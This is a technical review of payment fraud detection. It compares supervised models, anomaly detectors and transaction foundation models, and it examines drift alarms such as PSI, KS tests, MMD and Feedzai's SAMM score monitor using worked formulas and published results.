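Each model's threshold was set so that it flagged as many payments as there were frauds. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, so an F1 of 20% means that the model found a fifth of the frauds and that a fifth of its alerts were correct. The other two measures were AUC and AUPRC. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) explains that AUPRC is stricter than AUC when fraud is rare, because it depends on precision.

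These are the averages over ten runs for country A:

| Model | F1 2018 (%) | F1 2020 (%) | AUC 2018 | AUC 2020 | AUPRC 2018 (%) | AUPRC 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 21.52 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 18.74 | 0.31 |
| ECOD | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| COPOD | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Isolation forest | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
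| KNN | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| GOAD | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| NeuTraL-AD | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Internal contrastive | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| NPT-AD | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

And for country B:

| Model | F1 2018 (%) | F1 2020 (%) | AUC 2018 | AUC 2020 | AUPRC 2018 (%) | AUPRC 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
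| LightGBM | 17.15 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 34.84 | 2.68 |
| ECOD | 0.57 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 1.09 | 0.76 |
| COPOD | 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Isolation forest | 0.71 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| KNN | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| GOAD | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| NeuTraL-AD | 1.45 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| Internal contrastive | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
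| NPT-AD | 1.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

On the 2018 payments, LightGBM found about a fifth of the fraud in each country, while every anomaly detector found less than 2%. The bank kept its fraud rate confidential, but a random ranking has an AUPRC close to the fraud rate. The AUPRCs of the detectors that ranked payments almost randomly (AUC near 0.5) therefore suggest a fraud rate of roughly 0.15% in country A and 0.7% in country B. By that measure, most of the detectors were only a little better than chance, while LightGBM's AUPRC was about 50 to 125 times what chance would give.

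In 2020, LightGBM still had the highest AUC and AUPRC in both countries, but its AUPRC in country A was only about twice the chance level. Five of the eight detectors had a higher F1 than LightGBM in country B, but even the best of them found only 1.3% of the fraud.

### Why the scores fell

Anomaly detectors should still work well if only the fraud changes, because a good description of genuine payments would exclude the new fraud too. But genuine customers also changed, partly because the pandemic moved more of their shopping online. A detector trained on 2018 habits would score many harmless payments from 2020 as unusual. ECOD and COPOD kept similar AUCs, but those of KNN and NPT-AD fell close to chance in both countries, as did the isolation forest's in country B. Some detectors' AUCs fell less because they were already low.

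The researchers checked for a shift by measuring the distance between samples of 5,000 payments. Samples from different periods were further apart than samples from the same period, especially in country B. This confirms that the data changed but doesn't show why. Since the bank's records came as two separate datasets, some of the difference could come from how the bank prepared them.

The 2018 scores may also overstate LightGBM's performance. The ten runs used ten different splits of the same period, so the training data probably included payments made after some of the test payments. A deployed model can't train on payments made after the ones it scores. The drop in scores from 2018 to 2020 therefore reflects both real drift and a harder kind of test.

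Thimonier and colleagues recommend retraining LightGBM when the data shift, but they did not test a retrained version on the later payments. Few companies would go two years without retraining a fraud model. Worldline, for example, retrained its model daily.

### Is new fraud unusual?

Many researchers recommend anomaly detection as a defence against new kinds of fraud. For example, *ChequeMark* (2026) describes it as a complement to supervised learning because it adapts to new tactics. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (2025) expresses more doubt, because fraudsters try to make their insurance claims look normal and many unusual claims are honest.

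Thimonier and colleagues tested part of the argument by checking whether ECOD caught frauds in country A that LightGBM missed. Frauds that only ECOD caught made up 3.28% of the total, and those that only LightGBM caught made up 20.41%. LightGBM also caught 89% of the frauds that ECOD did. These figures imply that ECOD found about 30% of all the fraud and LightGBM about 47%. If their catches had been unrelated, about 16% of all the fraud would have been caught only by ECOD, instead of 3%. ECOD must also have flagged far more payments than in the main test, where it found less than 1% of the fraud, so even this small gain would have come with many false alerts. The researchers do not give separate figures for 2020, when new fraud should have been more common.

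Organised fraud can also be too uniform to look unusual. In *FRAUDGUESS*, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) looked for repetition in the records of an unnamed financial institution. For each card, they counted the payments, the different amounts and the different gaps between payments, and calculated the median amount. They plotted these quantities against each other and marked the cards that stood apart. One card had 66 payments, mostly of $0.99, about three minutes apart and mostly to one small merchant. The institution had considered these payments legitimate but confirmed them as fraud after a review. Another card had 65 small, round payments about 15 seconds apart, which the institution judged highly suspicious. A third had 16 payments about a second apart, and experts could not tell whether they were fraud.

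A detector that uses only amount and merchant won't normally flag a single $0.99 payment. Repetition can even hide an attack. If the repeated payments are in a KNN detector's training data, each has dozens of near-identical neighbours and gets an anomaly score close to zero. Cordeiro and colleagues found these cards because they measured repetition directly and people examined the results.

The same inputs helped with known fraud. An isolation forest with five inputs had an average precision of 21.4%. XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, reached 24.2% with more than 400 inputs. Of the 100 payments each model scored highest, 86% were fraud for the isolation forest and 71% for XGBoost. Of the top 1,000, 48% were fraud for the isolation forest and 71% for XGBoost. The isolation forest did far better here than on the French payments, but Cordeiro and colleagues had used fraud labels to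 choose its five inputs, so much of the supervised learning had happened before the detector started.

The best evidence that anomaly detection can catch a new attack comes from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave a language model up to 15 of a customer's recent payments and asked it to rate the risk of the next one. They compared it with CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, on 16,140 payments over nine weeks. In the eighth week, 206 of the 235 frauds belonged to a coordinated burst of low-value payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 38 percentage points more of the burst than a CatBoost model that was never retrained. Retraining CatBoost periodically added only 9 points, because labels took two weeks to arrive and the latest version had not been trained on the attack.

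Across all nine weeks, Sonnet's recall was 22 points below CatBoost's when Sonnet was given only the current payment, and 5 points above when it was also given the customer's earlier payments. But the attack was not entirely new to the system, because the instructions included a warning about bursts of card testing, in which criminals try out stolen cards. On high-value fraud, Sonnet's recall was 16 points lower than CatBoost's, and it overtook CatBoost only after Tan and colleagues added rules that a program had checked against confirmed labels. Sonnet took 1.4 seconds per payment on average, compared with less than 0.1 for CatBoost, so the researchers propose using it only for doubtful cases.

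Anomaly detection may be most useful before there are enough labels for other methods. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found that unsupervised methods, which use no labels, did best on simulated industrial data until about 20 to 50 labelled anomalies were available. After that, methods that used labels improved enough to overtake them, while the unsupervised methods got no worse. A large bank could collect 50 examples of a new fraud quickly, but only if its investigators checked the right payments.

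### Anomaly scores as inputs to a fraud model

A company can use both approaches by adding a payment's anomaly score to the inputs of a supervised model. The model can then learn when an unusual payment is likely to be fraud. For example, an unusual purchase might be risky if it comes from a new device but harmless if the customer is travelling. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes an earlier study of telephone fraud in which two supervised methods beat two unsupervised ones, and a combination of all four did best.

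*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a hybrid detector in which an autoencoder compresses each payment, and LightGBM receives both the compressed version and a distance that measures how unusual the payment is. The system sets its threshold from recent scores to keep false alerts within a set limit. If the threshold always selects the same top share of recent scores, the number of alerts stays about the same even when fraud doubles, so a monitor has to track the scores themselves.

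Extra inputs do not always help. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) added 64 automatically learned descriptions of how accounts were connected to an XGBoost model. The most useful moved the model's output by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.40 for a count of different senders.

### Transaction foundation models

In 2026, boosted trees were still hard to beat among ordinary classifiers. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven models on a public dataset of online payments with 20,663 frauds, and found that LightGBM had the best AUC and AUPRC and XGBoost the best F1. The strongest challengers are transaction foundation models, which first learn from huge numbers of payment histories without fraud labels, for example by predicting a hidden detail or the next purchase. Engineers then use labelled examples to adapt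 them to a task such as fraud detection. *CADENCE* (2026) lists such models from Visa, Revolut, Nubank and the fraud-detection company Featurespace.

*TransactionGPT* (2025), from Visa, reports that its best version beat the company's existing model by 22.5% on a confidential measure of anomaly detection. Two simpler versions that used the history of payments without the roughly 400 inputs Visa's engineers had designed did 87% and 90.5% worse than the existing model. A model that used those inputs but processed only one payment at a time beat the existing model by 7.7%.

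*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes models that the digital bank Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users. The largest had 64.7% higher fraud recall and 16.7% higher precision than Revolut's earlier fraud model. These are relative changes, so recall could have risen from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 82%. To measure how much pretraining on unlabelled histories helped, Ostroukhov and colleagues also trained a medium-sized model from scratch on the fraud task. The pretrained version had 17% higher recall and 8% higher precision.

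*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest comparison with boosted trees, a randomised test at the payment company Ant International. From June to October 2026, the company randomly assigned payments to its foundation model, an XGBoost model that it refitted periodically, or an existing neural network. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments, and the researchers later checked how much of the fraud was in the 0.5% of payments scored as riskiest. After that, the company used each model's scores to choose which payments to stop, with the same limit of 0.5%.

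| Model | Recall in the riskiest 0.5% | Chargebacks by value, relative to XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, refitted periodically | 7.39% | baseline |
| Existing neural network | 16.52% | 12.7% lower |
| Foundation model | 29.79% | 28.3% lower |

The company also reports that overall losses were 37.9% lower than with XGBoost across the whole test. The 28.3% figure is easier to interpret because it covers only the weeks when the models made decisions. Some chargebacks were still missing because the researchers stopped counting 11 days after the test ended. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair if chargeback delays were similar for all three models.

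One case from the same study shows why a longer history helps when each payment could look ordinary by itself. After the system rejected a payment, a fraudster tried another card from the same device and internet address. The system rejected that too, so the fraudster changed both the card and the device but kept the address. This third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first.

Foundation models have therefore overtaken boosted trees at some large payment companies. This has not changed the ranking of supervised and unsupervised detection, because all three models learned from labelled fraud before these tests. But foundation models may need fewer labels. In offline tests on two groups of merchants, Han, Jiang and colleagues found that a pretrained model with 25% of the labels had slightly higher recall than the same model trained from scratch with all of them. Their online test lasted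 only four months, too short to show whether a foundation model would hold up better than LightGBM did over a two-year gap.

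## Standard drift alarms in a thirty-day simulation

The model trained on the French bank's 2018 payments had lost most of its advantage by 2020, and a company would want an alarm long before then. The usual alarms, known as drift detectors, compare the inputs in a reference window with those in a target window. They use no labels, so label delay does not slow them down. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often five of these detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. One of the most widely used raised a false alarm every day of a thirty-day simulation.

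### Comparing old payments with new ones

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether new applicants resemble those a model learned from. The monitor sorts an input into groups, such as ranges of the amount, and compares the share of payments in each:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here q is a group's share of the reference window, p is its share of the target window, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose four ranges of the amount each held 25% of payments last month and now hold 15%, 20%, 25% and 40%. The PSI is 0.051 + 0.011 + 0 + 0.071, or about 0.13. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the traditional reading, in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one. Singh used another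 common threshold, 0.2. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that companies use such limits without knowing how often they produce false alarms.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no groups. If F(x) is the share of payments with a value of x or less, the test finds the largest gap between the two windows:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 60% of last month's payments were for €50 or less, but only 52% of today's are, D is at least 0.08. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution. With N and M payments in the windows, the p-value falls below 5% when D exceeds about

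1.36 × √((N + M) / (N × M))

With a very large reference window, this limit is 0.19 for 50 new payments and 0.10 for 200. The KS test therefore adjusts for the amount of data, unlike a fixed PSI threshold. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* offers both measures for a model's inputs and outputs.

PSI and the KS test check one input at a time, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole payments. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two payments are. A common choice is

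k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical payments and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by σ. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives MMD as a combination of three averages:

MMD² = similarity within old payments + similarity within new payments − 2 × similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, an old and a new payment are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to 0. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this, the monitor runs a permutation test. It pools all the payments, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the result, perhaps 100 times. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the results from these random splits are as large as the real one. Singh also tested least-squares density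 difference (LSDD), which compares whole payments by estimating the squared difference between the probability densities of the old and new payments.

Another method, adversarial validation, uses a classifier to compare old and new payments. The monitor labels each payment as old or new, trains the classifier to tell them apart and measures its AUC. Singh used logistic regression and raised an alarm when the AUC reached 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

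### Detectors that follow the errors

Another family of detectors follows the fraud model's mistakes one payment at a time. Let e be 1 if the model was wrong about a payment and 0 if it was right. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) and the closely related Page-Hinkley test add up the errors beyond the usual number:

new S = max(0, old S + e − μ − δ)

Here μ is the usual error rate and δ is a small allowance. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a limit. If μ and δ are both 1%, each correct decision lowers S by 0.02 and each mistake raises it by 0.98. If the error rate then climbs to 5%, S grows by an average of 0.03 per payment and reaches a limit of 3 after about 100 payments.

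The drift detection method (DDM) tracks the error rate p over all t payments so far, along with its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest, and raises an alarm when the current p + s exceeds the stored p plus three times the stored s. After 10,000 payments with 1% errors, s is about 0.1 percentage points, so the alarm comes when p + s reaches 1.3%. If the error rate then jumps to 5%, the alarm comes after about 500 more payments, because the 10,000 earlier ones still count towards the average. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps only a window of recent results. It tests different splits of the window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

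Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with inserted changes. In one test, they created sudden concept drift by replacing one class's labels with another's. SEED performed best, with an average rank of 1.1 out of 14, while ADWIN averaged 7.1, CUSUM 9.2, DDM 9.9 and Page-Hinkley 10.1. All five track the model's errors. A detector that used only the inputs averaged 13.1, although it came first when the change was a reordering of the inputs.

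In that benchmark, every detector received the correct label immediately after each prediction. At Worldline's 200,000 payments a day, the 500 payments that DDM needs in the example would arrive in about four minutes, but their labels could take months. Solozobov therefore considers DDM and ADWIN unusable for fraud in their original form. A company could instead give the detectors the investigators' quick labels, but those cover only the cards that the model already scores as riskiest.

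### Thirty days without drift

Singh's simulation used a public census dataset with about 30,000 records and 14 inputs, such as age. On each of 30 simulated days, a program drew a random batch of records from the reference data and compared it with them. Because nothing had changed, every alarm was false. Singh repeated the month with five random seeds for each batch size from 50 to 500. These are the average numbers of alarm days out of 30:

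| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

An average of 0.2 means one alarm in 150 simulated days, so the small differences between KS, MMD and LSDD could easily be due to chance. The PSI result is far too large to be explained by chance.

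PSI gives false alarms on small batches because it counts random variation as change. If ten groups each hold 10% of the reference data, a batch of 50 will rarely contain exactly five records from each. For small differences, ln(p/q) is about (p − q)/q, so PSI is about the sum of (p − q)²/q. In a random batch of n records, the average of (p − q)² is q(1 − q)/n, so each group adds (1 − q)/n. The shares q add up to 1, so with B groups the total is

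average PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1) / n

With ten groups, that is 0.18 for a batch of 50, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. It falls to 0.09 for a batch of 100 and 0.045 for 200.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the whole distribution. Without drift, PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/m + 1/n), where m is the size of the reference window. In 10,000 simulated comparisons, the average PSI was 0.0183, against 0.0180 in theory. (These figures fit two samples of 1,000 records, although the paper gives their size as 500.)

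This distribution explains Singh's result for batches of 50 but not for larger ones. With 50 records, the PSI of a single input should exceed 0.2 on about 35% of days. If any of 14 independent inputs can raise the alarm, there will be an alarm almost every day. With 100 records, the chance for a single input is only 1.8%, which would give about 7 alarm days in 30, but Singh reports 29. With 150 records, the distribution predicts about 0.2 alarm days, and Singh reports 12.2.

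Rare categories could explain the difference. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 records in each window and at least five expected records in every group, because the approximation is unreliable below that. A category that makes up 1% of the reference data will be missing from about 37% of batches of 100. PSI is infinite when a category is missing, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. Software often avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny share. If that share is 0.01%, each missing 1% category adds about 0.05 to the PSI. An input with many rare values, such as country of birth, could therefore pass 0.2 without any drift. Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of PSI, stays finite when a group is empty in one window.

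### Fourteen tests a day

A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate should raise 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If a monitor runs such a test on each of 14 inputs, and the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. That is about 15 days a month.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. With 14 inputs, each test gets 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, and the chance of any false alarm that day falls back to about 5%, but each input has to change more to trigger an alarm. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, a guide to the company's drift-detection software, also describes a less strict correction that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of detections that are false.

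Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms but made the detectors less sensitive. The study's tables support neither claim. At every batch size, KS, MMD and LSDD each raised the same number of false alarms with the correction as without it. The table of successful detections contains no corrected results, so it cannot show a loss of sensitivity. Singh also gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, which is 0.05 divided by 7, not by 14. MMD and LSDD don't require dividing by the number of inputs, because each tests all the inputs together in a single test.

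The alarm counts without the correction are also surprisingly low. Across all batch sizes, KS, MMD and LSDD averaged between 0.18 and 0.34 alarm days in 30, when a test with a 5% threshold should average 1.5. The supposedly uncorrected tests may therefore have used a stricter threshold. For the KS test, the software may be the cause, because Singh lists Seldon's library among the tools used, and the KS detector in Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks* applies the Bonferroni correction by default.

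Correcting for the number of inputs doesn't account for testing them every day. At a false alarm rate of 5% a day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Dividing 0.05 by 14 × 30 would keep that chance to at most 5% for the whole month, but a monitor that runs indefinitely has no final number of tests to divide by. It needs a sequential method, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm however long the monitor runs. The problem is also larger for real fraud models. Stripe's model has more than 1,000 inputs, so testing each one once a day at 5% would produce at least 50 false alarms a day on average.

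### Thirty days are not enough without a real change

A detector that never raised an alarm would have had a perfect score in the first experiment, so Singh also tested detection. The program gradually shifted the age input over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. With batches of 200, the detectors raised an alarm on these shares of the days with drift:

| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
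|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% |
| KS | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| Classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The KS test had the best balance of few false alarms and many detections. It took two days on average to detect the 20-year shift. However, the experiment suited this test because only one input changed, and the KS test checks each input separately.

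MMD missed even the 20-year shift. Singh attributes this to the default kernel settings, and the underlying problem could be that the inputs were on different scales. The study does not list rescaling among its preparation steps, and the census data include a statistical weight that often exceeds 100,000. Without rescaling, a 20-year difference in age would barely affect the distance between two records, because differences in the weight are so much larger.

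### When every difference is significant

Singh's batches were random draws from one dataset, so they differed only by chance. Real payments also differ between a Monday and a Saturday, and with enough data a statistical test will detect even the smallest difference. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank's customers change from 50% to 50.5% men. With 100,000 customers, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which would normally count as strong evidence of drift, but the PSI is only 0.0001.

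Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues at IBM found the same problem in practice when they monitored three models that forecast sales for retailers (*A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, 2022). With 332,000 records in each window, a KS distance of 0.0033 was enough for significance at the 5% level, and with 13.5 million records the threshold fell to 0.0005. Every KS test they ran was significant, but forecast accuracy stayed stable. In one comparison the distance was 0.065 and the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, yet the two distributions looked much the same when plotted.

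The IBM team wanted to know whether drift alarms give early warning of worse forecasts. They could not test this properly, because they had at most a few weeks of data for each model and accuracy never fell. Their result does show that a significant KS test is not enough reason to retrain a model.

A payment company would have the same difficulty. With a million payments in each window, the KS limit is about 0.002, so the test raises an alarm if the share of payments below €50 moves from 60% to 60.3%.

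PSI has the opposite weakness with this much data. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) notes that fixed PSI thresholds lead banks to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large. Suppose a company normally receives a million payments a day, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and criminals add 5,000 small payments to test stolen cards, more than tripling fraud. If the monitor sorts amounts into ten equal groups and all the new payments fall into the lowest, that group's share rises from 10% to about 10.4%. The PSI is about 0.0002, a thousandth of the usual threshold. The KS test would raise an alarm, but it probably would on an ordinary day too.

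One response is to decide in advance how large a change matters. du Pisanie and colleagues propose dividing the size of the change by the normal spread of the data, which gives a measure that does not depend on the number of records. In their example, a change from 50% to 50.5% men scores 0.01, far below their suggested limit of 0.1. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* uses a chi-square test that lets a bank set the amount of change it will tolerate. Both methods would miss the card-testing example if the company tolerated changes of that size in the overall mix. The company would then have to monitor small payments separately, or monitor inputs the attack changes more, such as the number of attempts per device.

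### American Express's faster comparison

Testing each input separately also misses changes in how inputs combine. For example, a company might receive as many large payments and as many night payments as before, but more of the large ones might now come at night. MMD can detect this, but it compares every payment with every other, so doubling the data quadruples the computation. A permutation test repeats that computation for each shuffle.

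*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, from a team at American Express, proposes a more efficient method. It splits the fraud model's training data, a reference window of payments and a target window of payments into equal numbers of small batches. It then takes one batch from each set and calculates the distance from the training batch to each of the other two. If nothing has changed, the two distances should be equal on average. The training data serve as a common starting point because some distance measures are always above zero, even between two samples of the same data.

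The monitor subtracts one distance from the other for each set of batches and applies a paired t-test:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of batches)

Suppose there are 100 sets of batches, the average difference is 0.004 and the standard deviation is 0.015. Then t is 0.004/0.0015, or about 2.7, and the p-value is below 1%, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Computing MMD on n batches of k payments takes work proportional to n × k². A permutation test on all the payments takes work proportional to B × (n × k)², where B is the number of shuffles. For 100 batches of 100 payments and 100 shuffles, the batched method takes one ten-thousandth of the work. It also works with other distances. The team tested it with earth mover's distance, which measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,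 which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities.

All the tests used simulated data with 100 inputs, not payments. The team gave each method roughly the same computing budget. The batched methods could therefore use 5,000 to 10,000 records per window, the permutation tests at most 100, and the KS test with Bonferroni correction 87,900. These are the shares of drifts that four of the methods missed in 100 simulations:

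| Change in the data | MMD, batched | KL, batched | MMD, permutation | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every average rises by 0.03 standard deviations | 25% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| Every variance rises by 1% | 96% | 16% | 95% | 95% |
| Every pair of inputs gains a correlation of 0.05 | 63% | 5% | 92% | 91% |

All the methods kept their false alarm rates between 3% and 6%, but no single distance was best for every change. The KS test detected the shift in averages every time but missed most of the new correlations, because each input still looked the same on its own. Batched KL divergence detected the new correlations but usually missed the shift in averages. The comparison favours batching because the permutation tests had little data, but a company with limited computing power would face the same choice.

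The team then trained classifiers to combine the results of four tests (the KS test and the batched method with each of the three distances), using 170 earlier comparisons in which they knew whether drift had occurred. The best classifier, a small neural network, was correct 71.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for batched KL divergence and 33% for the KS test. These accuracies are hard to interpret because 12 of the 13 test scenarios contained drift, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have been correct 92% of the time. The neural network also had a false alarm rate of 9%, compared with 4% for KL divergence, so some of its extra detections came from raising alarms more readily.

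To build such a classifier, a company needs a history of comparisons with known answers, and the drifts in that history have to resemble future ones. In the simulation, the training and test drifts were of the same kinds. The t-test also assumes that the batches are independent. Real payments from the same customer, shop or hour tend to be similar, so the false alarm rate on card data could be well above the test's nominal 5%.

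## Feedzai's monitor of fraud scores

A monitor that tests every input of a fraud model runs hundreds of tests a day, and many of the changes it finds make no difference to the model's decisions. Monitoring the model's scores avoids much of this testing and many of these irrelevant changes. Each payment has only one score, which is available immediately and reflects the inputs in proportion to their effect on the model. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, describe SAMM, a score monitor they built at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. SAMM needs no labels. It looks for sudden changes, over a few hours to a few days, and with each alarm it produces a report to help people find the cause.

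### Half a day against the three days before

SAMM's target window holds the most recent payments, and its reference window holds the ones immediately before them. In early trials, very short windows gave noisy results and very long ones hid small changes. Pinto and colleagues settled on half an average day's payments for the target window and three days' for the reference window. For a shop with 5,000 payments a day, the windows would hold 2,500 and 15,000 payments. Both windows move forward by one payment each time a new payment arrives.

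The windows cover a fixed number of payments, not a fixed number of hours, so random variation stays about the same from day to night. But this also prevents SAMM from detecting a change in volume. If the number of payments doubles but the mix of scores stays the same, the target window covers six hours instead of twelve, and its scores look no different.

SAMM sorts the scores in each window into a histogram and measures the difference between the two with Jensen-Shannon divergence:

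JSD = ½ Σ p × log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q / m)

Here p is the share of target payments in one score range, q is the share of reference payments in that range, and m is the average of p and q. The result is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose there are only two ranges, low and high. In the reference window 99% of payments have low scores and 1% have high ones, while in the target window the shares are 97% and 3%. The averages are 98% and 2%, so the two sums are

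- target: 0.97 × log₂(0.97/0.98) + 0.03 × log₂(0.03/0.02) = 0.0032
- reference: 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.98) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.02) = 0.0045

and the divergence is half their total, or about 0.0038. Even a tripling of high scores therefore gives a value close to zero. If high scores rose from 1% to 5%, the divergence would be 0.011.

For small changes, Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly proportional to PSI. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence when some groups are small, because it stays finite even if a group is empty. It also raises slightly fewer alarms than PSI. In simulations by Karasan and Hekimoğlu with 200 records in each window and a 5% target for false alarms, its false alarm rate was about 4.3%, compared with up to 6.1% for PSI. It detected 27% of real changes, while PSI detected 32%.

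The formula ignores how far apart the ranges are, which is a weakness for scores in particular. A group of payments that moves from 0.1 to 0.2 can count as much as one that moves from 0.1 to 0.9. Conde, Moreira and colleagues at Feedzai later found, in *Lightweight Automated Feature Monitoring for Data Streams* (2022), that the formula was less sensitive than the KS distance to changes in numerical data. Pinto and colleagues had tried the KS distance and other alternatives on scores and seen no great difference, except that some of the alternatives were noisier.

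### A threshold based on past values

SAMM calculates a new divergence with every payment, and the resulting series is its signal. The signal is never exactly zero, because two random samples always differ a little. With ten score ranges and no real change, Karasan and Hekimoğlu's formula gives an average signal of about 0.0008 at the shop with 5,000 payments a day and 0.0001 at a shop with 40,000. One fixed threshold would not suit both shops, so SAMM sets a separate one for each fraud model, normally at the 95th percentile of all the signal values so far.

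SAMM uses an algorithm called SPEAR to avoid storing and sorting millions of past values, which would be slow. SPEAR stores only the boundaries of a fixed number of bins, chosen so that each bin holds about the same number of past values. With 20 bins, the lower edge of the top bin is the 95th percentile. When a new value arrives, SPEAR adds it to its bin and then shifts the boundaries until the estimated counts are equal again. A high value moves the threshold up slightly, and a low one moves it down.

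This kind of threshold produces alarms even when nothing has changed. In a stable stream, about 5% of signal values will be above the 95th percentile. Over seven months, that is about 11 days above the threshold. The high values come in runs, because only one payment enters the target window at a time, so neighbouring values are almost the same. A value above the threshold is high for this model, but there may be nothing wrong.

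The moving reference window causes a different problem. If an attack lasts a week, it fills both windows after three and a half days, so the signal falls back towards zero while the attack continues. The signal rises again when the attack ends, so the return to normal may set off an alarm. A slow drift over several months may never raise an alarm, because any half-day looks much like the three days before it.

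### The alarm report

After an alarm, someone has to find out which payments caused it. To help, SAMM trains a second model, made up of 50 boosted decision trees, to tell the two windows apart by the payments' inputs and fraud scores. Singh's simulation used a similar classifier to raise the alarms themselves.

The second model gives a target payment a high rank if few reference payments resemble it. If the alarm came from 50 gift card purchases on new devices, those purchases should rank at the top. The report lists, for example, the 100 highest-ranked payments, along with details an analyst might recognise, such as email addresses and card identifiers. It also gives the dates and times of the windows and the ten inputs that best distinguish them.

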